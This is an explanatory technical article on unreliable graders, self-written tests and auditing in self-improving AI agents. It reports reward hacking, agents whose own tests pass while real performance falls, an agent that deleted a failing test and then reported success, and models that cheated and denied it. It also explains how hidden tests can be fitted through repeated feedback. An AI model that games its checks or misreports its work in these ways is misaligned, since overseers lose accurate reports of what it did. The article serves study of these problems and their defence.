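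Their setup also gave the policy few chances to make the mistake that Luo and colleagues found. The workspace had one drawer, one bowl and one mug, and the instructions did not distinguish between the two cubes. The same grader could do worse in a cluttered kitchen.

Correct labels don't guarantee improvement either, because the training method itself can make a policy worse. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) used success labels from a simulator and measured progress on 1,000 object placements per set of tasks, none of them used for training or selection. With one training method based on imitation, the policy got worse when the loop accepted every update. After six rounds, success was 8.4 to 15.5 points higher with a gate that kept a new policy only if it did at least as well as its parent on a fresh set of test placements.

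### Checks to run on the initial policy's episodes

Luo and colleagues' rule needs only rollouts from the initial policy, so a builder can apply it before training. Their checks used 120 to 512 rollouts. The builder should first sort the rollouts by outcome, using human judgment or simulator measurements rather than the grader's scores. Besides successes, the categories should include every failure that could look like a success on camera, such as moving the wrong object, leaving a peg unseated or dropping something after the last frame.

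The builder then scores all the rollouts with the proposed grader and compares the mean for each type of failure with the mean for the outcomes it competes with, which are usually all rollouts. If the policy mainly chooses between two objects, as in the stacking task, the comparison should be with successes alone. A simple test for this is to swap the objects' positions and see whether the policy changes its choice. In all nine of Luo and colleagues' main experiments, the rule correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow more than under the true reward, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

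When a grader only passes or fails rollouts, the mean score is the share that pass. Suppose 17% of rollouts succeed, 14% are wrong-object failures and 69% fail in other ways. If the grader passes 90% of the successes, 60% of the wrong-object failures and 5% of the other failures, it passes about 27% of rollouts overall. Wrong-object failures therefore pass more than twice as often as the average rollout, so training will probably make them more common, even though the grader rejects 86% of all failures.

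The check also works on real video. When Luo and colleagues scored the initial policy's 120 trials on the physical robot, the mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. But only 10 of those trials were wrong-object failures, and a rarer type of failure might not appear at all. The builder can fill such gaps by staging failures, for example by steering the robot to open the wrong drawer or holding its gripper between the camera and the object.

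Two further tests don't require running the robot again. One is to score the same videos with an instruction that names a different object. If the scores barely change, the grader isn't using the object's name. The other is to compare the grader's scores with evidence it doesn't use, such as footage from a second camera or a photograph taken several seconds after the robot lets go.

If a type of failure scores too high, the builder should change the grader before training, then score the same rollouts again. A grader that passes this check may still give wrong scores later, because training can produce failures that the initial policy never made. People should keep sorting a sample of rollouts by type during training. In the main drawer experiment, success rose in all eight runs with Robometer, so only a separate count of wrong-object failures would have revealed the problem.

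## Letting an agent write the tests it must pass

The reward models in the previous section stayed fixed while the robots trained. Many language-model agents now improve by rewriting their harness (the prompts, tools and control code around the model), their skills (written procedures they can reuse) or a program they are developing, without changing the model's weights. They keep the edits that seem to help, and in some systems they also write the tests used to judge those edits.

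A policy trained against a fixed test suite can exploit only the mistakes the suite misses, but an agent that edits the suite can also change which mistakes those are. Suppose an agent maintains a program that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle returns a ball to break bricks. The agent simplifies the program and forgets that the ball bounces off the side walls. It then updates the tests to match, and none of the new tests includes a wall. The program now plays worse but passes every test because the tests share its mistake, as with the faulty date parser in the first section.

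### Self-rewriting agents with a fixed test

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with benchmark scores. Their system starts with one coding agent and repeats four steps:

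1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. For example, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

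These gains are easier to trust because the agents could not change the benchmarks or the rules of the archive. The gains also carried over to tasks that were not used for selection. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. In a separate run with a different goal, one agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

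### Self-rewriting agents with their own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let agents change the tests as well as the program. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and a few tests, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read its code, its test results and any earlier feedback, then submitted a new program and new tests. The program's self-score, between 0 and 1, was usually the share of those tests it passed.

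The team also scored each program in a version of the game that the model never saw, with changes such as occasionally repeating the previous action. The final score was an average over 30 games. Guo and colleagues call it a "verifier-deployment gap" when the self-score stays high while this hidden score is low, falling or unable to recover.

In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final self-score was at least 0.70. In 15 of them, the program scored below random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself full marks in every game:

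| Game | Self-score | Hidden score | Random play | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | 1.00 | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.00 | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

The count of 15 overstates some of the failures. Six are Pong programs that lost every point, and random play does almost as badly. Other cases are clearer failures, such as the three models whose Seaquest programs scored nothing. The models also couldn't test for game changes they didn't know about, so part of the gap comes from the hidden conditions rather than from careless testing. But anyone building an agent that will face unfamiliar conditions has the same problem.

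Guo and colleagues separate two failures that an agent inside the loop can't tell apart. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a good policy but its tests already pass, as in GPT-5.5's Pong run. In a failure to retain, it finds a good policy and then loses it in later edits. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program scored 17.6, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout.

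The two failures need different remedies. Keeping the best version so far prevents the second, but it doesn't help an agent that never found a good policy. The team concludes that weaker models tend to damage strategies they have already found, while stronger ones are more stable but still misjudge how well they will do in the hidden game. The team's later Breakout comparison doesn't fit this neatly. GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points from its peak and MiniMax-M2.7 lost only 2.3, probably because MiniMax's peak score was so low.

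### What the visible evidence can support

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any rule that accepts or rejects updates using only what the agent can see. Let α be the probability of rejecting a good update and β the probability of accepting a bad one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋),

where P₊ is the distribution of visible evidence after good updates and P₋ the distribution after bad ones. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ give to the same event.

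To prove the bound, let A be the set of evidence for which a rule accepts an update. The evidence falls in A with probability 1 − α after a good update and β after a bad one. These probabilities can't differ by more than TV, so 1 − α − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the bound.

If TV is at most 0.2, then α + β is at least 0.8, so at least one of the two error rates is 0.4 or higher. Suppose 90% of good updates and 70% of bad ones pass all the tests, and the agent has no other evidence. Accepting only the updates that pass rejects 10% of the good ones and lets in 70% of the bad ones. Accepting every update rejects no good ones but lets in all the bad ones.

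The quantity 1 − α − β is J, the measure from the section on verifiers, applied to updates instead of answers. The bound therefore means J can't exceed TV, however well the agent reasons about its evidence. New tests can raise the limit, but only if good and bad updates tend to give different results on them. The bound doesn't show that an agent's own evidence is always poor, or how large TV was in the Atari runs.

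### The sealed acceptance test

To supply better evidence, Guo and colleagues added a hidden test that compares each new version with the current one. They call the method SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. One round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program together with new tests.
2. The system runs basic validity checks and rejects the submission if it fails them.
3. The agent's tests produce a self-score, which the system logs but doesn't use in the decision.
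4. The system runs the current program on a fixed set of hidden cases and averages the results to get b.
5. It runs the new program on the same cases to get c.
6. It calculates the allowed drop, δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where δ_min is a minimum and ρ is a fraction of the current score.
7. If c ≥ b − δ, the new program and tests replace the old ones. Otherwise the system keeps both the old program and the old tests.
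8. The agent learns only whether the system accepted or rejected its submission.

The agent can't make the hidden cases easier, because the system chooses them. The comparison with the current version catches a program that still works but has become worse. A one-bit answer gives the agent little to optimise against, although repeated use can still make a hidden test less reliable. Rolling back the tests along with the program keeps the next round from starting with tests written for a rejected version.

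The allowed drop keeps small random differences from blocking useful changes, but it also permits a slow decline. Suppose b is 12, ρ is 5% and δ_min is 0.1. The system then accepts any version that scores at least 11.4, and that version becomes the standard for the next round. Ten consecutive updates that each lose 5% would lower the score from 12 to about 7.2, and the system would accept all of them. Also comparing each new version with the best earlier one would prevent this.

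### How the sealed test compared with self-imposed rules

Guo and colleagues compared SEAL on Breakout with rules that leave the agent in charge of its own tests. One rule allowed the agent only to make its tests stricter. Another required the agent's program to beat a trivial baseline. A third rolled back any version that failed the agent's own tests. The table gives the average hidden-test score over three runs, and the last column is for a version of SEAL that showed the agent its hidden-test scores.

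| Model | No rule | Stricter tests only | Beat a baseline | Own tests as gate | SEAL | SEAL, scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
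| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The first two rules did worse than no rule for four of the six models. A stricter test doesn't help if it covers the wrong situations. A program whose score has fallen from 18 points to 5 also still beats a baseline of 2. SEAL had the highest average for every model, though for one model it tied with the version that revealed scores.

Revealing the scores never helped and lowered the average for five models. This supports keeping them secret, but three runs are too few to measure the effect. For example, Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, but its three SEAL runs spanned about 52 points.

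The number of proposals could differ between conditions in these runs, so some of SEAL's advantage could have come from extra search. The team therefore ran a smaller comparison with four models and equal numbers of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the agent's own tests as the gate and 15.4 with SEAL. Without a gate, programs finished an average of 6.9 points below their peak, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 points for the two gates. All three conditions reached similar peaks, so the gates helped mainly by preserving good programs.

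This result also weakens the case against self-written tests. The agent's own tests achieved about 80% of SEAL's improvement and slightly outperformed SEAL for DeepSeek. But the same kind of gate had done little for GPT-5.5 in the main experiment, where its programs averaged 7.2, compared with 19.9 here. Rolling back bad updates clearly helps, though how much a hidden test adds is less certain.

Beyond Breakout, SEAL raised the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. Both ties were in Pong, where DeepSeek and MiniMax still lost every point, as expected if neither had found a policy worth keeping.

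The sealed test can also lead to the wrong choice. In a longer DeepSeek run on Breakout, SEAL accepted a second program because the hidden-test score rose from 12.7 to 14.2. In the separate deployment evaluation, that program scored 13.8, while the first had scored 17.6. SEAL then rejected all 19 later proposals, whose hidden-test scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. This prevented a further decline but kept the worse of the two accepted programs. Saving every accepted version would at least let a builder go back to the better one.

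### Why a good grader can misjudge the next update

The test in that run judged 19 poor programs correctly but made the wrong choice between the two good ones. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a grader can be accurate overall and still make such mistakes. It uses the term "improvement fidelity" for how well a grader's verdicts on the updates an agent actually proposes match the real effects of those updates.

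The proof uses an example with 100 policies, numbered from worst to best, and a grader that scores them all correctly except that it swaps the scores of policies 57 and 58. The grader's ranking has a correlation of more than 0.9999 with the true one. But if the agent has policy 58 and proposes replacing it with 57, the grader scores the change as an improvement, though it makes the policy worse. An agent that proposes only this change will be graded wrongly every time.

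A grader can more reliably tell whether a change is an improvement when the change is large. If its score for any policy is off by at most ε, its estimate of the difference between two policies is off by at most 2ε. With errors of up to 2 points, an apparent gain of 5 means a real gain of at least 1, but an apparent gain of 3 could be a loss of 1. A grader that works well early in a project may therefore fail later, when the remaining improvements are small.

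Verdicts can also be wrong because a new policy changes its environment. When a self-driving car merges more aggressively, other drivers react differently, and a poker player's opponents adapt to a new strategy. Wang and colleagues tested this in Leduc, a simplified form of poker. When opponents had one step to respond, 2.5% of the apparent improvements were actually losses. When they had eight steps, 51.7% were. In 51 of 90 decisions across three game environments, none of the updates that the low-compute grader ranked best was actually the best.

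Better evaluations take more resources, so the team developed a method, PIVOT-KG, that uses them on the updates where the result is most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidate updates, the average loss from choosing the wrong one was 0.0055 with PIVOT-KG and 0.0435 when the evaluations were spread evenly. The method helped substantially in Leduc, a simple poker game, but made little difference in Kuhn, an even simpler one. In Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games, the result was unclear.

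The graders in these experiments were fixed and came from outside the agent. An agent that writes its own tests has the same problem, and its tests are more likely to miss flaws in the updates it proposes. A builder should therefore evaluate a grader on pairs of old and new versions of the agent from the self-improvement loop. The most useful measure is the share of accepted updates that made the agent worse.

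### What happens over longer runs

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, measured how often apparent improvements fail to carry over. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), who reprinted the study in *SpecBench*, asked three models to improve programs over 100 steps. The agents saw a public score, while the team kept a more realistic score private. An attempt counted as reward hacking if the public score improved but the private one didn't.

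Some of the tasks were to speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. On these tasks, 73.8% of attempts counted as reward hacking. The figure was 46.8% on a set of algorithm problems, where the private score just used more test cases.

Not all of these attempts exploited a flaw in the test. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, and a small cost elsewhere can cancel that out. The attempt would then count as reward hacking even if the kernel itself was sound. The change over time is more informative. On the kernel tasks, the share of tasks with public gains exceeded the share with private gains by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100, so later steps mostly added gains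 that appeared only in the public score.

Zhao and colleagues also asked the agents to review their own history for signs of reward hacking. On the kernel tasks, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when a review followed each score improvement. On the algorithm problems, it rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same reviews. Reviews at random times gave erratic results, so even the apparent benefit could be partly noise. A 15% chance of review after each step lowered the kernel rate to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% didn't lower it at all. The reviews gave the agents no new measurements, so the information bound suggests they could help only where the agents had overlooked evidence they already had.

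In the main SpecBench experiments, agents built 30 larger programs, such as databases and compilers. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked features used together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had earlier passed a well-known suite of more than 900 programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. It compiled most valid programs correctly but also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that defines the same variable twice. The earlier suite could not have revealed this problem because it contained only valid programs. An agent that writes its own tests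 can easily leave out a whole category of tests in the same way.

Reward hacking can become less common even when agents are selected by score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports such a decline along a line of self-improving agents. The researchers selected the agents by a numeric grade, then checked them on 38 kernel problems not used in the selection. They could not identify which of the agents' changes caused the decline.

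### Letting the metric improve too

There are good reasons to let the tests change. Alex Iacob, who worked on the Red Queen Gödel Machine, argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that a fixed test comes to limit what the agent can achieve. Some tasks, such as writing business reports, have no reliable test to begin with. The safer designs let the tests change but tie each change to something the agent can't rewrite.

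*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Double Ratchet, a system that builds a metric from small detectors that each check for one kind of flaw. It searches for combinations of detectors that agree with ten trusted reference examples, and it also uses agreement among unlabelled outputs. It then audits the result against further trusted examples held out from the search. The agent's skills evolve alongside the metric.

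On code, database queries and reports, Double Ratchet produced 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same skill loop achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric. When the team removed the safeguards that tied the metric to the reference examples, the metric no longer detected anything useful.

A metric that agrees with all ten examples could still be wrong on about a quarter of similar cases, so the separate audit matters. On the report task, the evolved skills ended up gaming the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and repairing one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

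The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) changes its grader only at set points. Between those points, one frozen grader scores every agent. Meanwhile, new graders compete on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and one replaces the current grader only if it does better on them. The system then erases all scores that depended on the old grader, so that it never compares scores from different graders.

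On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, agents from this system passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for agents from a search with a fixed evaluator. Both searches also used the benchmark's own tests, so the evolving grader only supplemented an outside check. The evidence is weaker where no such check exists. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a review of self-improvement research by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), notes that the system's own evolved grader was on the panel that scored its mathematical proofs. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03, about the same as a human-engineered one at 4.08.

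Skills need similar checks, since an agent can fill its library with advice that doesn't help. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which skills written by language models gave no benefit over having none. *R²Flow* (2026) tests the old and new versions of its skill library on the same held-out tasks before accepting a change. It rolls the change back if the new version is meaningfully worse in success, cost or speed. Chen and colleagues report that most of the edits R²Flow accepted based on its training reward raised that reward but lowered the held-out score.

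*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports progress even without outside feedback. The agent and evaluator both revise their procedures while working on a single task, and the evaluator uses tools to inspect the result. To check a budget spreadsheet, for example, it reads the cells and recalculates the totals instead of looking only at the headings. On 600 office-automation tasks, the method succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single attempt by the base model.

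That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the method made six attempts at each task. Using the original evaluator to choose the best of six ordinary attempts already reached 31.2%. Letting the evaluator change raised the full method's score by only 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs. A search guided by the real benchmark scores reached 42.6%. The task requirements and acceptance rules stay fixed, and the method resets after every task, so a bad test can't carry over to the next one, whereas in the Atari experiments it could.

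### How strong the evidence for self-improvement is

The review by Chen and colleagues covered 114 studies from October 2026 or earlier, including 90 that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks that weren't used to choose between versions. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently. An AI assistant did much of the initial coding of the studies and was too generous. In a random sample that people checked, the figures for such systems were 45% and 14%.

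Separate test tasks matter because a loop can seem to improve by luck alone. Suppose an agent proposes 99 edits that have no effect, and the system keeps an edit whenever its noisy score beats the current one. Chen and colleagues calculate that the system will accept about four of the edits on average. The final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so if the standard deviation is 2 points, the agent will seem to have improved by about 5 points.

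The same calculation can be applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine. For an agent that solves 20% of tasks, a score from 60 tasks has a standard deviation of about 5 points. If 80 edits had no effect and their errors were independent, the best score would still be about 12 points too high. The reported gain was 30 points, so luck is unlikely to explain it, and the agent's gains on the other benchmark are further evidence against luck. A reported gain of 10 points from a similar search would be much weaker evidence of improvement. Lu (2026) likewise argues in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a new version's better score isn't enough to show improvement in deployment, and that the selection process needs its own guarantee against errors.

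There is even less evidence that the improvement process itself gets better. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed this gave an earlier and a later version of the process the same starting point and the same budget. Without such a comparison, a later version may look better only because it started with a system that was easier to improve.

In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for the changes, so their scores from different rounds may not be comparable. If an agent deletes the only two failing tests out of 20, its pass rate rises from 90% to 100%, but its score on a fixed reference would stay the same because the program hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues recommend recording every change to an evaluator, the reason for it, who authorised it, and the scores on a fixed reference before and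 after.

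## Auditing self-assigned labels against independent checks

An agent that grades its own work can report a rising success rate while it gets worse. To audit for this, auditors take a sample of rollouts the agent has already labelled, check independently whether each one succeeded, and use the disagreements to correct the reported rate. The verifier tests described earlier do much the same before training, but their results apply only to the policy as it was then.

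### The audit step by step

1. Write down what counts as success before looking at any results, including when to judge it. For a robot that puts away mugs, this could be "the mug is upright on the shelf ten seconds after the robot lets go".
2. Draw one random sample from the rollouts that the agent labelled as successes and another from those it labelled as failures.
3. Remove the agent's label, its score and its own account of how the attempt went.
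4. Have a checker that the agent can't influence label every rollout in the sample, and have a second checker label some of them again.
5. Compare the two sets of labels to estimate the false-positive and false-negative rates.
6. Use those rates to correct the reported success rate.
7. Repeat with new rollouts at regular intervals, and whenever the grader or the tasks change.

Checking only the claimed successes shows how many of them are wrong, which matters because fine-tuning would imitate those rollouts. But it doesn't show how many real successes the agent missed, so it can't give the overall success rate.

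Hiding the agent's label matters because people tend to agree with a verdict they have already read. With coding agents, the closing summary must be hidden too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent had to convert a set of integration tests. It deleted one that was failing, then reported that it had converted the tests. A checker who started from that report would have had to notice that a test was missing.

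Checkers also need a way to record that they can't tell whether a rollout succeeded. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen rollouts are unclear, the auditors can count them all as successes, then all as failures, and report the resulting range of 5 percentage points.

### Correcting the reported success rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of successful rollouts that it marks as successes, or 1 minus its false-negative rate. If p is the true success rate, the agent will report

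reported rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

The first term counts the real successes that the grader passes, and the second counts the failures that it passes. Solving for p gives

p = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Suppose an agent reports 70% success, and an audit finds a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.30. A month later the agent reports 80%. If the error rates are still the same, it has improved a great deal. But training may have taught it to produce failures that look like successes, and the false-positive rate may now be 0.60:

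| | Reported | False-positive rate | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 70% | 0.30 | 61.5% |
| A month later, old error rates | 80% | 0.30 | 76.9% |
| A month later, new error rates | 80% | 0.60 | 57.1% |

With the new rates, the agent's success fell by more than 4 points, while the success it reported rose by 10. Someone who relied on the first audit would have overestimated its success by almost 20 points.

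The denominator of the formula is J, the measure from the section on verifiers. J falls from 0.65 in the first audit to 0.35 a month later, which also makes the correction less precise. A 5-point error in the false-positive rate shifts the corrected success rate by about 3 points in the first audit and about 6 points in the later one. If the formula gives a success rate clearly below 0% or above 100%, the error rates no longer apply to the rollouts.

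The error rates must also account for how the auditors drew the sample. Suppose the agent marked 700 of 1,000 rollouts as successes and the other 300 as failures, and the auditors checked 100 of each. They found that 16 of the claimed successes had failed and 10 of the claimed failures had succeeded. Within the sample, the agent passed 16 of 106 actual failures, or 15%. But each claimed success in the sample represents 7 rollouts, and each claimed failure represents only 3. Across all 1,000 rollouts, the agent passed an estimated 112 failures and rejected 270, so its false-positive rate is about 29%, nearly twice the 15% found in the sample.

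The same counts give the true success rate without the formula. Scaled up, they come to 588 successes among the 700 rollouts and 30 among the 300, or 61.8% overall. The formula is needed only to apply audited error rates to rollouts that nobody has sampled, such as next month's, and it works only as long as those rates hold.

### Why the error rates move

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models judge each other's solutions. A verifier mentioned earlier rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That difference is even larger than the rise from 0.30 to 0.60, which may itself look extreme.

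The weaker models made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often made one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, so the result looked sound. Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, so they didn't show that training a single model would have the same effect. But a self-improving agent is supposed to become a stronger generator, which is a good reason to expect its remaining mistakes to become harder to catch.

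With the stronger model's false-positive rate of 83% and a sensitivity of 95%, J (the difference between the two) is only 0.12. An error of 1 percentage point in the reported rate then becomes an error of about 8 points in the corrected rate, and the agent's labels are almost useless.

A grader's error rate can also change because the tasks change. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found a likely cause in their own verifiers, which often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, a verifier's own mistake could then lead it to reject a correct solution. An agent that moves on to harder tasks may therefore seem to get worse partly because its grader rejects more correct solutions.

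A builder can separate these causes by saving some audited rollouts and having the grader grade them again later. If the verdicts change, the grader has changed. If they stay the same but the error rates on new rollouts are higher, the policy or the tasks have changed.

### How many rollouts to check

As with the verifier tests, a grader with no errors in 100 checks could still have an error rate as high as about 3%, because a grader with that rate has a roughly 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error.

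The 100 cases must be failed rollouts, because a false positive can occur only on a failure. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, 100 random rollouts will include only about 10 failures, and finding no errors on those 10 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%. As the agent improves, auditors have to check more rollouts to learn how it grades its failures.

Stratified sampling helps when the worrying cases are rare. The auditors divide the rollouts into groups, sample each group separately and weight the results by group size. Suppose a coding agent changed a test file in 200 of 10,000 rollouts that it labelled as successes. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of these and has a 13% chance of containing none. If the auditors instead check 50 from this group and 50 from the rest, they might find 25 false successes in the first group and 2 in the second. The overall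 share is then

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 4% ≈ 4.9%.

Without the weights, the overall rate would appear to be 27%. Half of the checks went to 2% of the rollouts, so the estimate for the other 98% depends on 50 checks and is uncertain by several points. Auditors who need both the overall rate and the rate for the suspicious group should first choose enough ordinary rollouts to estimate the overall rate, then add extra ones from the suspicious group.

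### Using the unchecked labels as well

An agent may have labelled 10,000 rollouts when people have time to check only 400. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. It takes the average of the cheap labels and adds a correction from the checked sample:

estimate = average self-assigned label on all the unchecked rollouts + average of (checked label − self-assigned label) on the checked ones,

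where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If the agent reports 70% success, and the 400 checks reveal 46 false positives and 12 false negatives, the average difference is (12 − 46)/400, or −0.085. The estimate is 61.5%, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The 400 checks on their own would give 2.4 points, and people would have to check about 640 rollouts to match the combined estimate.

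The benefit shrinks as the grader gets worse. In the drifted case, with a false-positive rate of 0.60, the same 400 checks give about as much precision as 408 checks used alone. The estimate is still correct on average, because the method doesn't assume that the self-assigned labels are accurate.

The correction assumes that the checked labels are right and that the checked rollouts were drawn at random from the same population as the rest. Last month's checks therefore can't correct this month's labels if the policy has changed. Auditors shouldn't use the 400 checked rollouts both to tune the grader and to correct it, because a grader will look too accurate on examples it has learned from.

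*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to a model that grades its own answers, because the judge and the evaluated model are the same.

Zhou and colleagues cite related work on language models that balances cheap, weak judges against expensive, strong ones. Robotics researchers have used prediction-powered inference to combine many simulated trials with a smaller number of real trials that serve as a check. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, but the real trials have to represent the conditions the builder cares about.

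### What makes a check independent

The agent must not be able to write, see or influence an independent check. The check's errors must also be uncorrelated with the agent's, which is harder to arrange. Suppose the agent's grader passes 30 of 100 failed rollouts, and the checker mistakes 10 of the 100 for successes. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, about 3 of the 10 will be rollouts the grader also passed. The checker then labels 90 rollouts as failures, about 27 of which the grader passed, and the audit correctly finds a false-positive rate of about 30%. If the grader also passed all 10, the audit finds 20 out of 90, or 22%. The checker is equally accurate in both cases, but it misses a third of the grader's false positives in the second case and only about a tenth in the first.

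Adding more model judges is a natural response, since a majority of several judges should be wrong less often than one. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each of which 100 people had also answered. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

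effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, independent judges. The panel agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy or combining their votes in more elaborate ways recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

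The questions were deliberately varied, and people also disagreed about many of them, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. But people's errors were less alike than the models', and Kohli found about two effective votes on a separate task, choosing the better of two answers.

Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, close to the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. On one set of comparisons, six leading models were worth 1.88 independent votes, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.83. But the leading models were individually more accurate on those comparisons, so a panel with more independent votes doesn't necessarily make fewer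 mistakes.

A check that uses different evidence is usually better than another opinion on the same evidence. For the mug robot, the check could be a scale under the shelf, and for a coding agent, it could be whether users reopen the bug within a week. If models have to do the checking, auditors should measure how often those models approve the agent's known false positives, because overall accuracy doesn't show this.

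Asking the agent how it got its result provides no independent evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### How repeated use wears out a hidden test

A hidden test gives an unbiased estimate the first time it is used. Once its results influence what the agent tries next, the agent starts to fit the test, even if it never sees the answers.

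An agent that knows nothing can score about 69% on a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by submitting 400 random answer sheets and learning only whether each scored above or below half. It keeps the sheets that scored above half, reverses every answer on the others, and then gives the majority answer to each question. On new questions, it would still score 50%. The agent needs only one bit of feedback per sheet, so a gate that reveals only "accepted" or "rejected", like the sealed acceptance test in the previous section, also becomes less reliable with repeated use.

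Theorists have proposed ways to slow this down. In the reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, the developer first measures a result on development data. If the result on the hidden data is close, the system only confirms the development figure, which reveals very little about the hidden data. Otherwise, it releases the hidden result with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards the same year, publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best.

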